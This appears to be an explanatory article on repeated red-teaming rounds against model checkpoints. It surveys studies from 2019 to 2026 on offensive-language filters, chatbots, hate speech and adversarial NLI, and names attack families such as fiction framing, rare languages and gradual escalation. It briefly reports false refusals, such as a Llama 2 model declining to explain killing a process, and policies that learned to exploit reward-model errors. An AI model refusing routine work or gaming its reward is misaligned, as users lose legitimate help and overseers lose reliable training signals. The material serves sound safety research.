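# Repeated red-teaming rounds against successive model checkpoints

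## How a round of attack and retraining works

Red-teaming an AI model means trying to make it produce harmful or forbidden output to find its weaknesses. A developer can do this once, shortly before release, and publish the findings, or do it repeatedly during training. In each repeated round, people attack the newest version of the model, and the developer then retrains it on what they found. Researchers at Facebook used such rounds in 2019 to make a filter for offensive language harder to fool, and by 2026 AI developers were running them on models close to release.

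A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training, and the target model is the checkpoint under attack. Writers are the people who compose the attacks (crowdworkers, annotators or red teamers in much of the literature), and increasingly a second language model does the writing. An attack succeeds when it produces a violating response, an output that breaks the exercise's safety guidelines. A round is one cycle of attacking the target model, retraining it and putting the new version up for attack.

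### The loop

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the loop in four steps: build, break, fix, repeat. In more detail, the loop works as follows.

1. The developer trains a checkpoint and puts it behind an interface where writers can send it messages.
2. Writers attack it, usually seeing the outcome of each attempt before they make the next.
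3. The writers, or other people, label the responses as violating or acceptable, or say which of two is worse.
4. The developer adds the labelled examples to the training data.
5. The developer retrains the model.
6. The new checkpoint replaces the old one as the target, and the writers start again.

The second step depends on feedback. Dinan and colleagues gave their crowdworkers two tries at every point, so that they could learn from a failed first message. The labelling step is needed because a writer who earns a bonus for successes has a motive to count failures as successes. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran the loop on the task of judging whether a sentence follows from a passage. At least three other workers relabelled each example without seeing the original label, and the writer got the bonus only if the example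 passed this check.

### What the retraining consists of

A filter only sorts messages into safe and offensive, so a successful attack with its correct label is a training example. Chatbots are harder to retrain because a dangerous request has many acceptable answers and no single correct one. Developers therefore collect preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, labeled to show which response is better or, in safety work, less harmful.

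On these pairs they train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. (Anthropic calls it a preference model.) Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, give the usual rule for turning two scores into a prediction about the label:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a score 2 points higher for A predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one part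 of a longer sequence of training stages, which is how developers use it today.

Training a model against attacks can cause false refusals, in which the model declines a legitimate request because it looks unsafe. Chaudhari and colleagues mention an early Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to kill a process, a routine computer operation.

### Why writers attack the newest checkpoint

One reason to attack the latest checkpoint in each round is that people who write attacks against an older one spend time on faults that the last retraining already repaired and miss any that it introduced. *MART* (2023), an early system in which one model attacks another, renews its attacks at every iteration because new vulnerabilities may emerge after each update.

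The other reason concerns the reward model and would apply even without attacks. A reward model learns from responses that an earlier checkpoint wrote. RLHF then moves the chatbot toward responses that score well, and these soon look unlike anything in the reward model's training data. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure from Anthropic's 2022 training to show the size of the shift. On average, the trained model gave its responses more than e^25 times the probability that the starting model gave them. That is a factor of about 70 billion for a whole response, which is the product of the ratios for each word. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that the first reward model sees mostly low-scoring responses, so its scores are least reliable for the high-scoring responses that training pushes the chatbot to produce. Meta gave this loss of accuracy as its reason for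 collecting fresh comparisons before each new tuning of Llama 2.

The two reasons call for slightly different data. Sending old attacks to the new checkpoint and labelling its responses would help the reward model with unfamiliar responses, but it would uncover few new weaknesses, so somebody also has to write new attacks.

### Where programmes differ

A programme can keep its target static, so that writers attack the same model throughout, or make it dynamic by updating it after every round. Wallace and colleagues ran both versions for 20 rounds with separate groups of writers. Writers fooled the static model at a roughly constant rate and the dynamic model less and less often. The constant rate suggests that writers were not simply getting tired or running out of ideas, which makes it more likely that the decline against the dynamic model reflects a change in the model.

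The developer must also decide whether to train on data from every round or only the latest, and whether to continue from the last checkpoint or return to a common starting model each time. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared these options over four iterations, using a large reward model in place of human labellers. Pooling the data from all iterations and restarting from the same initial model worked best, though training the reward model on pooled data takes more compute each round. Runs that continued from the last model could not recover once they had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. Most methods gained little after the third iteration. The experiment used a language model of only 410 million parameters and ordinary instructions with no attackers, so its results apply more to the mechanics of retraining than to safety.

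Some programmes have people attack several checkpoints at once. From the second round on, Dinan and colleagues required each message to get past both the original filter and the latest one. This stops writers from collecting points for faults in only one of the two, but it also means they get no points for a message that the original filter caught and the new one misses, which is the kind of fault a bad update creates. Dong and colleagues took the two responses in each pair from different versions of the chatbot. This helps because RLHF tends to make a model's responses more alike, and a labeller learns little from comparing two near-copies.

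Practical limits determine how often rounds can run. Lambert describes a typical six-week contract in which data vendors deliver weekly batches, much of the early data is wasted, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. In 2022, Anthropic updated its models about once a week.

### Three measures

The attack success rate is normally the share of attacks that draw a violating response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that this rate depends heavily on the number of tries. Suppose a request draws a violating response 1% of the time. A tester who sends it 392 times and counts a success if any response violates will succeed with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. The researchers also sent 160 plain, undisguised requests to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses highly varied, and,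 counting success the same way, got a rate of 83%. An earlier study, with one response per request and a different judge, had reported 31%.

Whoever decides what counts as violating, whether a person or a model, also makes mistakes. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

(share of violations the judge catches) × α + (share of acceptable responses it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

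In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The same problem can arise between successive checkpoints. If retraining changes how a chatbot phrases its answers, the judge may make different errors, and the measured rate can change even if safety hasn't.

Success per hour is the number of successful attacks a writer produces in an hour of work. It equals success per attempt multiplied by attempts per hour, so unlike success per attempt, it reflects how long attacks take to write, which may increase as the easy ones stop working. But it also varies with the writers' skill and the speed of the interface.

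A replay test runs the successful attacks from earlier rounds against a new checkpoint to see whether old repairs have held. *RvB* (2026) reports a replay test over four rounds, in which later guardrails blocked more of the attacks from every round. This is good evidence against forgetting, but such a result is weaker evidence of general robustness when the replayed attacks were also used for training. For this reason, Dinan and colleagues kept part of each round out of training to use as a test.

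### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot is vulnerable to three kinds of attack: harmful requests framed as fiction, harmful requests in a less common language, and long conversations that approach a harmful subject gradually. Writers make 100 attacks on the first checkpoint. Fiction works best, so they use it most, and they all happen to write it as a chapter of a novel. The developer retrains the model on the 46 successful attacks, and the writers make another 100 attacks on the new checkpoint.

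| Family of attack (invented data) | Round 1: successes / attempts | Round 2: successes / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction, as a novel chapter | 36 / 60 (60%) | 2 / 40 (5%) |
| Less common language | 6 / 20 (30%) | 12 / 40 (30%) |
| Gradual approach | 4 / 20 (20%) | 4 / 20 (20%) |
| All attacks | 46 / 100 (46%) | 18 / 100 (18%) |

Success per attempt has fallen by more than half, although two of the three families of attack work exactly as well as before. The writers noticed that novel chapters had stopped working and switched to other languages. This change in the kind of attacks people write as the easy ones fail is called drift. It hides part of the improvement here, because with the first round's mix of attacks, the success rate against the second checkpoint would have been 13%.

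The new attacks also take longer to write. If writers produced 12 attacks an hour in the first round and 5 in the second, successful attacks per hour fell from about 5.5 to 0.9. That is a sixfold drop, compared with a drop of about two and a half times in success per attempt. In a replay test, the new checkpoint resists 40 of the 46 old attacks, or 87%.

Someone then tries another form of fiction, video game dialogue, and 11 of 20 attempts succeed. The training data contained dozens of chapters from novels and no game dialogue, so the model learned to refuse the chapters. The patch works against one attack in the family but not the rest, and neither the success rate nor the replay test showed this. The patch might also make the model refuse an honest novelist.

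*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) provides evidence for this last pattern. An attacking and a defending model trained against each other, and the analysis matched every new attack with the most similar one from the previous iteration. In the later part of training, attacks whose nearest match had succeeded did better than the others by 12.0 percentage points while the defender stayed fixed. This advantage was almost as large just after a defender update, at 11.2 points, and the data rule out a drop of more than 3 points.

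### Three questions for the history

A falling attack success rate may mean the model is safer, but in the example the rate also depends on other factors, such as the mix of attacks and the time they take. The rate can also rise during retraining. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), where the attacking model learned as well, its median success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% early in training to 40% at the end, despite 12 defender updates in each run. Different measures can move in opposite directions. Over three iterations of *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76%, while the average convincingness of the responses it obtained fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. Whether that defender improved depends on whether one cares more about any violation at all or about usable harmful content.

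Drift may lead writers who can no longer succeed with obvious attacks to deeper weaknesses that real attackers would eventually find. They may also start writing contrived attacks that nobody outside the exercise would use, in which case the later rounds add little protection for the effort involved.

The data may overfit to the target model, correcting its particular errors while doing little against other attacks or for other models. Checking for this requires attacks from outside the loop or a different model trained on the same data, because replaying old successful attacks cannot show whether the improvement generalizes. *CHASE* reports a test with five attack methods kept out of training. The average harmfulness score of the responses fell from 0.272 after the first iteration to 0.115 after the third, so the defender's improvement did carry over to these methods, though those that were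 hardest to stop at the start were still the hardest at the end.

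## 2019 to 2021: Crowdworkers against offensive-language filters and chatbots

Language researchers borrowed from computer security the idea of having one group build a system while another tries to break it. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes three contests held in 2015, in which teams wrote small programs with security requirements, such as a simulated cash machine that had to communicate safely with its bank. Each contest had three phases of about two weeks each. Builders wrote the program, breakers read its source code and submitted test cases that exposed faults, and builders then fixed the faults.

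The scoring discouraged breakers from submitting many test cases for the same easy fault. A security flaw earned four times as many points as an ordinary bug, breakers who found the same fault split the points for it, and each team could submit only a limited number of test cases against any one program. In the fixing phase, failing test cases that a single repair resolved counted as one fault, and the builders lost points for it only once. In the spring 2015 contest, builders resolved 2,252 test cases with 375 repairs, or about six per repair.

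Nobody can count faults this way in a trained language model. A developer who retrains on 1,000 successful attacks doesn't know whether the attacks exposed 1,000 separate weaknesses or ten, so it's hard to tell how general the repair is.

*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) adapted the contest to language. Builders supplied systems that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and breakers made small changes to sentences so that a system would get one version right and the other wrong. This worked against each of six systems on 24% to 29% of the pairs. The contest ran once and had no fixing phase. Ettinger and colleagues noted that models tend to ignore negation because it is rare in ordinary text and mistakes on it are penalized little during training. They also expected users to attack any released system for fun. Microsoft had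 already shut down its chatbot Tay after users goaded it into offensive posts, which Dinan and colleagues cite as a reason for their 2019 work.

### Three rounds against a filter

Dinan and colleagues used crowdworkers instead of expert teams, restored the fixing phase and repeated the whole sequence. Their target was a filter that marked a single message as safe or offensive. They built it on a 12-layer version of BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018 that is tiny by 2026 standards. They trained it on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, roughly a tenth of them offensive.

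On Wikipedia comments kept out of training, the filter had an F1 score of 83.3 out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that really are offensive, with recall, the share of offensive messages that the filter flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if both are high, so a filter cannot do well by flagging everything.

Writers tried to compose messages that they considered offensive but the filter marked as safe. The instructions defined an offensive message as one that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger from the internet. Writers could earn up to five points, with two tries at each. Half the time, the interface gave them a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to keep the messages varied. Each round collected 1,000 messages that got through. The researchers then trained a new filter on the Wikipedia comments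 and the messages from every round so far. From the second round on, writers had to beat both the latest filter and the original.

The writers' average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then to 1.6. Figures in the paper's appendix help explain why, because they give both filters' verdicts on every message the writers tried, including the failures.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
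| Writers' average score, out of 5 | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 |
| Messages that passed the original filter | 74.3% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Messages that passed the latest filter | 74.3% | 31.7% | 19.1% |
| Messages that passed both | 74.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% |

The original filter is a control, like the static model in the 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues. The writers' messages passed the original filter more often over time but had much less success against the latest filter, so the falling scores reflect a change in the filter.

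Retraining seems to have introduced few new faults. In rounds 2 and 3, fewer than 1% of messages got past the latest filter but not the original. However, writers had no reason to look for such faults, because each message had to beat both filters.

### How the attacks changed

For comparison, Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers for another 3,000 offensive messages with no filter to beat. This set makes it possible to separate the effect of having a filter at all from drift between rounds.

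| Share of offensive messages | Ordinary collection | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containing profanity | 18.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Containing the word "not" | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 9.8% |

Profanity fell mostly between ordinary collection and round 1, before any retraining on attacks. The original filter had learned to flag swear words from Wikipedia, so messages containing them rarely got through. Between rounds 1 and 3, profanity fell only from 26 messages in 1,000 to 12. The share of messages containing negation is better evidence of drift, because it barely changed in round 2 and then nearly doubled in round 3.

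The evidence on subtler language comes from annotators who read 100 ordinary messages and 100 from round 1 without knowing which were which. They found figurative language in 11% of the ordinary messages and 19% of the round 1 messages, sarcasm in 3% and 6%, negation in 12% and 23%, and profanity in 13% and 0%. Understanding the message required knowledge of the world in 8% of the ordinary messages and 14% of the round 1 messages. With samples of this size, the differences in figurative language, sarcasm and world knowledge could be due to chance.

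The annotators did not read any messages from rounds 2 or 3. Their results show what writers do when they face a filter, but they don't establish the paper's plausible claim that writers moved toward figurative language and world knowledge as the filter improved over the iterations.

### What each retraining repaired

Dinan and colleagues kept 100 offensive messages from each round out of training and tested every version of the filter on them, mixed with nine times as many safe messages. The table below gives F1 scores. The last row is for a filter trained on the ordinary messages instead of the attacks.

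| Filter | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks | Ordinary offensive messages | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 (by design) | 0 (by design) | 0 (by design) | 68.1 | 83.3 |
| After round 1 | 71.8 | 0 (by design) | 32.1 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| After round 2 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0 (by design) | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| After round 3 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 | 83.7 | 78.0 |
| Trained on ordinary messages | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 | 88.0 | 82.1 |

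The zeros result from how the messages were collected. A message entered the round 2 data only if the original filter and the filter from round 1 had both marked it as safe, so neither can catch any of the round 2 messages. Likewise, the original filter and the filter from round 2 can't catch any of the round 3 messages. This also affects the paper's combined score for the three rounds of attacks, which rises from 40.6 after the first retraining to 55.5 and then 67.6. The first two figures each include one such zero, so the rise exaggerates the improvement.

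Reading down the columns gives a form of replay test on messages that the filters had not trained on. The final filter scored slightly lower than its predecessor on rounds 1 and 2 because it flagged more safe messages. But it also caught more of the attacks, 86 out of 100 in round 1 (up from 81) and 59 out of 100 in round 2 (up from 57), so there is no sign that it had forgotten them.

The repairs were less complete in later rounds. After training on 800 messages from a round, the new filter scored 71.8 on the remaining messages in round 1, 64.4 in round 2 and 59.9 in round 3. The final filter still missed half the offensive messages in the round 3 test. Either the later attacks had less in common with each other, or they depended on things a model of this size could not learn from so few examples.

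Because of the zeros, the table provides little evidence about whether one round's data help against the next round's attacks. The best evidence comes from round 3, when the round 1 filter was no longer a target and caught 22 of the 100 offensive messages. The filter trained on ordinary messages caught 8, even though its training data had three times as many offensive messages from crowdworkers. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the round 1 filter learned more from the attacks than how to recognize those particular messages.

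They also show that the previous filter would have caught 22 messages that got past the second-round filter. Some disagreement between the two is expected, since writers had selected messages for their success against the newer one.

The filter's F1 score on its original task, Wikipedia comments, fell with every retraining, from 83.3 to 78.0. The decline came entirely from precision, which fell from 85 to 71, while recall rose from 82 to 86. For every 100 offensive comments, the final filter caught about 5 more than the original and wrongly flagged about 20 more harmless ones. A wrongly flagged comment is the filter's equivalent of a false refusal. On ordinary offensive messages, the final filter scored 83.7, which was better than the original but below the 88.0 of the filter trained on that kind of message, again because of false alarms.

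The choice of threshold may explain part of this. The researchers set it to maximize the filter's score on attacks, and a lower threshold would catch more offensive messages and flag more harmless ones even if the filter's ability to tell them apart were unchanged. But the data collection was also one-sided, because writers looked for offensive messages that the filter missed and not for harmless ones that it flagged. The safe examples in the new data came from friendly small talk.

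### Conversation as a new attack surface

In a fourth collection, writers saw part of a conversation and had to continue it with an offensive reply. Their average score rose to 2.89, although they faced the final single-message filter, the hardest target so far. Three rounds of attacks had trained the filter to recognize messages that were offensive on their own, but these replies were offensive because of the message before them. For example, an encouraging reply can be harmless on its own but cruel if the previous speaker has just asked about hurting themselves. Writers could also imply something offensive in fewer words, and their messages were about a fifth shorter than in round 3.

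The size of this reversal is uncertain. The appendix reports that 76.8% of the new messages passed both filters. With two tries per point, that rate would give an average score of about 4.7. The same calculation comes within about 0.1 of the reported scores for the first three rounds. The two figures for the fourth collection are inconsistent, but both indicate that writers found the task easier than in round 3.

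Fixing this weakness required both examples in which context mattered and a model that could use the context. Dinan and colleagues trained several classifiers on the new messages. A simple one that averages the meanings of words got worse when it also received the preceding conversation, with its score falling from 37.1 to 23.6. A BERT model improved from 59.0 to 66.4, provided that its input marked which part was the conversation and which was the reply. Writers did not then attack the improved filter.

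The fall in scores over the first three rounds was therefore real, but the scores measured only how hard it was to get a single message past the filter. They could not predict what would happen when writers gained another way to cause offence.

### From breaking a filter to provoking a chatbot

In these experiments, people wrote the offensive text themselves. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) instead asked crowdworkers to make a chatbot write it, which is closer to how developers now red-team. In each 14-turn conversation, a crowdworker tried to provoke the chatbot and marked each of its responses as safe or unsafe. Three other people checked the labels. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 5,784 conversations. About 40% of their messages are offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those.

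Writers attacked a fixed collection of ten chatbots, most of them versions of Facebook's BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters. Some had a safety filter. Writers did not go on to attack retrained successors, so these were not rounds in the full sense. The safety comparisons come from a static test of 180 conversations, 30 from attacks on each of six BlenderBot versions. Each system under test wrote the next response, and people judged whether it was acceptable.

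| System | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|
| BlenderBot with no filter | 55.0% |
| With the 2019 filter that reads context | 78.2% |
| With a newer filter trained on the same sources | 87.2% |
| With a filter also trained on attacks against chatbots | 94.4% |

The best fix in this study added a filter and left the chatbot itself unchanged. When the filter detected unsafe language from the user or the chatbot, the chatbot changed the subject. Xu and colleagues also trained BlenderBot to change the subject without a filter, but this raised acceptable responses only to between 68% and 78%.

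New attacks account for only part of the filter's improvement. The third row of the table shows a gain of 9 points over the 2019 version with no new safety data from writers, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to better pretraining on online discussions. Adding the attacks on chatbots gained another 7 points. Some of the weaknesses that writers exposed in 2019 were thus limits of the underlying model, and a better base model removed them. The success rates from these years may therefore not hold for current systems, especially since even the larger of the new filters had only 622 million parameters.

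The attacks on chatbots provided useful training examples that the earlier data lacked. Dinan and colleagues had released their data from each round, so the new filters could train on it. A large filter trained on this and other older data scored 85.9 on the 2019 attacks but only 60.7 on the conversations with chatbots. After training on such conversations as well, it scored 80.8 on them and lost just 2 points on the 2019 attacks. It still scored 78.3 when the researchers cut the conversations down to single messages, so most of the gain came from the content of the attacks and only a little from the context.

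This time the repair did not increase false alarms. In friendly conversations, the chatbot changed the subject in 4.9% of its responses with the 2019 filter and in 0.3% with the best new filter. People who compared conversations found the new version about as engaging as BlenderBot without a filter.

But the 94.4% is a weaker result than it may look, because the test conversations came from attacks on other chatbots. Nobody reported a success rate for attacks on the improved system itself, where writers would have seen which approaches failed and tried others. The 2019 experiment measured this kind of adaptation by sending writers back to attack again.

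Xu and colleagues also studied the writers, and their findings suggest that attack success can change for reasons unrelated to the model. Many writers began with profanity, which existing filters already caught. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to recommend open questions on sensitive topics, writers used less offensive language and drew more unsafe responses. In a programme with repeated rounds, such a change in instructions would look like drift and could hide an improvement in the model.

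People who went on to do the task repeatedly were already better at it on their first attempt, so the pool of writers became more skilled over time. Writers also improved with practice. Within a conversation, the odds of an unsafe response rose by about 15% with each later position. The researchers believe that writers were discovering the particular chatbot's weak points. That is probably part of the explanation, but writers also became more offensive as conversations went on. This may explain some of the increase, since chatbots responded offensively to about a third of offensive messages, compared with 12.9% of safe ones.

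### Hate speech, attacked from both sides

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) returned to filters with a larger and more carefully managed programme. Over four rounds, twenty trained and paid writers produced about 41,000 entries against a hate-speech filter with 125 million parameters. They wrote hateful entries that the filter might miss and harmless ones that it might flag. From the second round on, they also wrote a second version of each entry, changed just enough to reverse its label, for example by changing the target of an insult from a group of people to the local council. These pairs make it harder for a filter to succeed by reacting only to the mention of a group.

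The dataset included failed attacks as well as successful ones, so the researchers could report an error rate for each round. That rate fell from 54.7% to 34.3%, then to 27.8% and 27.7%.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries misclassified | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Hateful entries that the filter missed | 49.2% | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |
| Harmless entries that it flagged | 64.6% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 23.7% |
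| Implicit hate, as a share of hateful entries | not recorded | 15% | 24% | 29% |

(The paper's prose swaps the hateful and harmless figures for the first and last rounds, but the version in its table is the one that fits the totals.)

After round 2, the overall error rate improved only because of harmless entries. Writers had slightly more success with hateful entries in round 4 than in round 2, partly because they moved toward implicit hate, which was much harder to detect than threats or open insults. If round 4 had had the same mix of hate as round 2, the error rate on hateful entries would have been about 29%, roughly the same as in round 2. So even after allowing for the change in mix, two more rounds of retraining did not make the filter noticeably harder to fool with new hateful entries.

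The large fall between rounds 1 and 2 does not reflect a like-for-like comparison either. Half the entries in round 2 were edited versions that writers made without seeing the filter's verdict, so they were less direct attacks than anything in round 1. The error rates appear to include them. The instructions also changed. Writers received a list of known weaknesses in round 2, took inspiration from real hateful content online in round 3, and each concentrated on a particular group in round 4. After round 2, the organizers banned templates in which writers reused one sentence and changed only the group. They found that writers had used them partly to cover more groups and partly to accumulate successes against a known weakness.

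Vidgen and colleagues argue that the error rate understates the filter's progress because the writers had become more skilled and their entries more difficult. Tests on fixed data partly support this. Each score below is the mean of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries, and each filter had trained only on data from rounds before the one in which writers attacked it.

| Filter attacked in | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
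|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Round 2 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Round 3 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Round 4 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Training on the first round doubled the filter's score on that round's test but did not improve its scores on the tests from rounds 3 and 4. This is close to a textbook case of overfitting. Training on the second round raised the scores on both later tests by about 14 points, before the filter had been trained on any data from those rounds. Training on the third round added almost nothing.

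The kind of data seems to have mattered more than the number of rounds. A filter trained only on round 2 data scored 77.4 and 74.9 on the last two tests, about as well as the filters trained on all the data up to that point, while one trained only on round 1 data scored 47.7 and 52.4. The second round introduced both the edited pairs and the list of weaknesses, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. The later tests also contained edited pairs, which would favour a filter trained on such pairs.

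The filters were also tested on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short test cases for hate-speech filters. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first filter to 95% for the fourth. The second filter got 91% of the hateful cases right but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share than the first filter. The fourth got 93% of the harmless cases right. Later rounds therefore reduced the false alarms that followed the first retraining, and attacking the filter with both hateful and harmless text probably helped. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that their list of weaknesses overlapped heavily with HateCheck, so the test was not fully independent. They also stress that passing it shows only the absence of particular weaknesses, not general robustness.

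*Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) extended the series to hate expressed with emoji, which the first four rounds had barely covered. Existing filters, including a widely used commercial one, did poorly when an emoji replaced a threatening verb or the name of a group. *Hatemoji* started from a filter trained on all four earlier rounds, which handled written hate well. Ten writers attacked it in three weekly rounds, producing 5,912 entries, half of them edited versions with the opposite label.

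A retrained filter could become the next target only if it did well on the earlier text-only rounds as well as on the latest emoji round. The resulting filters were much better at detecting hate expressed with emoji and remained good at detecting it in text. As with conversational context in 2019, the earlier rounds had left a weakness that appeared only when writers were instructed to use a different form of attack.

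## 2020 to 2022: Controlled tests of adversarially collected data

The rounds against hate-speech filters did not show how much of the improvement was general and how much was specific to the model under attack. Language researchers were arguing about the same question on tasks unrelated to safety. Such tasks are easier to study because each example has an agreed correct answer. Researchers can also pay people for both ordinary examples and attacks, then compare what a model learns from each.

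Most of the experiments used one of two tasks. In natural language inference, a model reads a passage and a sentence, called the hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the passage, contradicts it or does neither. In question answering, a model reads a passage and a question and picks out the words in the passage that answer it. An attack in these studies is an example, not necessarily harmful, that people get right and the model gets wrong.

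### The dispute

Paid writers of examples tend to repeat themselves, and their habits can reveal the answers. Wallace and colleagues trained a model to judge hypotheses without showing it the passages. It was still right on 75% of ordinary crowdworkers' examples, compared with about 59% for always choosing the more common label. A model that learns such shortcuts scores well on similar examples but fails on others. Supporters of adversarial collection argued that writers trying to fool a model will find its shortcuts, and that retraining on their examples will remove those shortcuts.

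Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, replied that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They objected that selecting for failure removes everything the target already does well, even if it is essential to the task. They called this "mode-seeking" as opposed to "mass covering", meaning that the examples cluster around the target's weak points instead of covering the full range of language the task involves.

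They also warned that such tests reward models that are "different without being better". Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but never the same ones. On a test made only of questions the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0% and the second 100%, although they are equally good.

Bowman and Dahl's worry about benchmarks also applies to training data. Writers might concentrate on a few odd constructions that confuse the target model, and a model trained on these would learn little about the rest of the task.

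Earlier evidence of this kind came from active learning, a technique in which a model picks the examples for people to label, usually those it is least certain about. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, pointed out that the dataset depends on the model that chose it, while labelled data usually stay in use longer than any one model. They let three types of text classifier choose training data and then trained each type on the others' choices. The chosen data beat a random sample of the same size in only 37.5% of these transfers, compared with 60.9% of cases in which a model trained on its own choices.

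Most of the differences were one or two percentage points, but some were large. On customer reviews, one type of neural network scored 74.1% after training on random data and 65.2% after training on data that a committee of networks of another type had chosen. Always guessing the more common label would have scored about 64%.

Results were better on a second task, finding the names of people, places and organizations in text, where chosen data helped consistently even after a transfer to another model. Active learning also differs from red-teaming because the model selects existing text, while red-teamers can write new text. Lowell and colleagues therefore gave a reason to test adversarial data on other models, but they could not tell from their result what such a test would find.

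### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds of adversarial data collection for natural language inference. A writer received a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and had to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but fooled the model. The writer saw the probability the model gave each label and could try up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. A success counted as confirmed only if at least two other people agreed with the writer's label.

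The researchers targeted BERT in round 1 and RoBERTa, a stronger model, in rounds 2 and 3. They trained RoBERTa on data from the earlier rounds as well as on ordinary data. They trained several copies from different random starting points and chose one at random for each turn, so that writers could not exploit the faults of a single copy.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia passages only |
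|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Apparent successes | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Confirmed successes | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Seconds per confirmed example | 199 | 355 | 284 | 337 |

Most of the fall in the success rate came between rounds 1 and 2, when the researchers also switched to a better model and gave it more ordinary training data, so that fall is weak evidence about the effect of retraining on attacks. The fairest comparison is between rounds 2 and 3 on Wikipedia passages, because both rounds used the same type of model, source of passages and limit on tries. The rate fell by about a seventh between those rounds, from 8.1% to 6.9%.

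Checking confirmed 62% of apparent successes in round 1 but only 49% in round 2. As the target model improves, it makes fewer real errors, but writers keep making mistakes, so bad examples become a larger share of apparent successes. In any programme with many rounds, later rounds therefore need more careful checking than early ones.

The types of attack that succeeded also changed between rounds. Nie and colleagues classified 500 successful attacks from each round. The share that relied on numbers and dates fell from 38% to 32% and then 10%, while the share that relied on the meanings of words rose from 13% to 21% and then 27%. Part of the change in round 3 may come from the passages, which by then included fiction, news and transcripts of speech. These probably contain fewer dates and ages than Wikipedia articles.

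Nie and colleagues tested the attacks as training data by replacing some of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with an equal number of examples from the three rounds. Accuracy on new attacks rose from 45% to 73% for round 1, from 26% to 43% for round 2 and from 27% to 42% for round 3. Guessing would score 33%. Scores on ordinary tests changed by half a point or less.

The researchers also used outside tests of particular skills. After RoBERTa had trained on the attacks, its accuracy rose from 62% to 81% on numerical reasoning and from 82% to 86% on one set of antonyms. Its accuracy changed by less than a point on negation, misleading word overlap, long inputs and spelling mistakes. About a third of the attacks in the first two rounds had involved numbers. The improvement thus extended beyond the attacks themselves, but apparently not far beyond the kinds of reasoning that writers had chosen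 to attack.

Training on one round's attacks helped little against the next round's. BERT scored 28.9% on the round 2 attacks before any adversarial training and 32.6% after training on round 1, which is no better than guessing. Adding round 2 to its training raised its score on round 3 from 29.3% to 33.4%. But as in the 2019 tests by Dinan and colleagues, these figures understate the benefit, because the round 2 attacks had all fooled models trained on round 1.

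### Is the target at a disadvantage?

The results in *Adversarial NLI* suggest that the attacks were partly specific to RoBERTa. After training on the same data, BERT scored about 5 points lower than RoBERTa on an ordinary test but came within a point of RoBERTa on the attacks from rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues concluded that the two models had different weaknesses.

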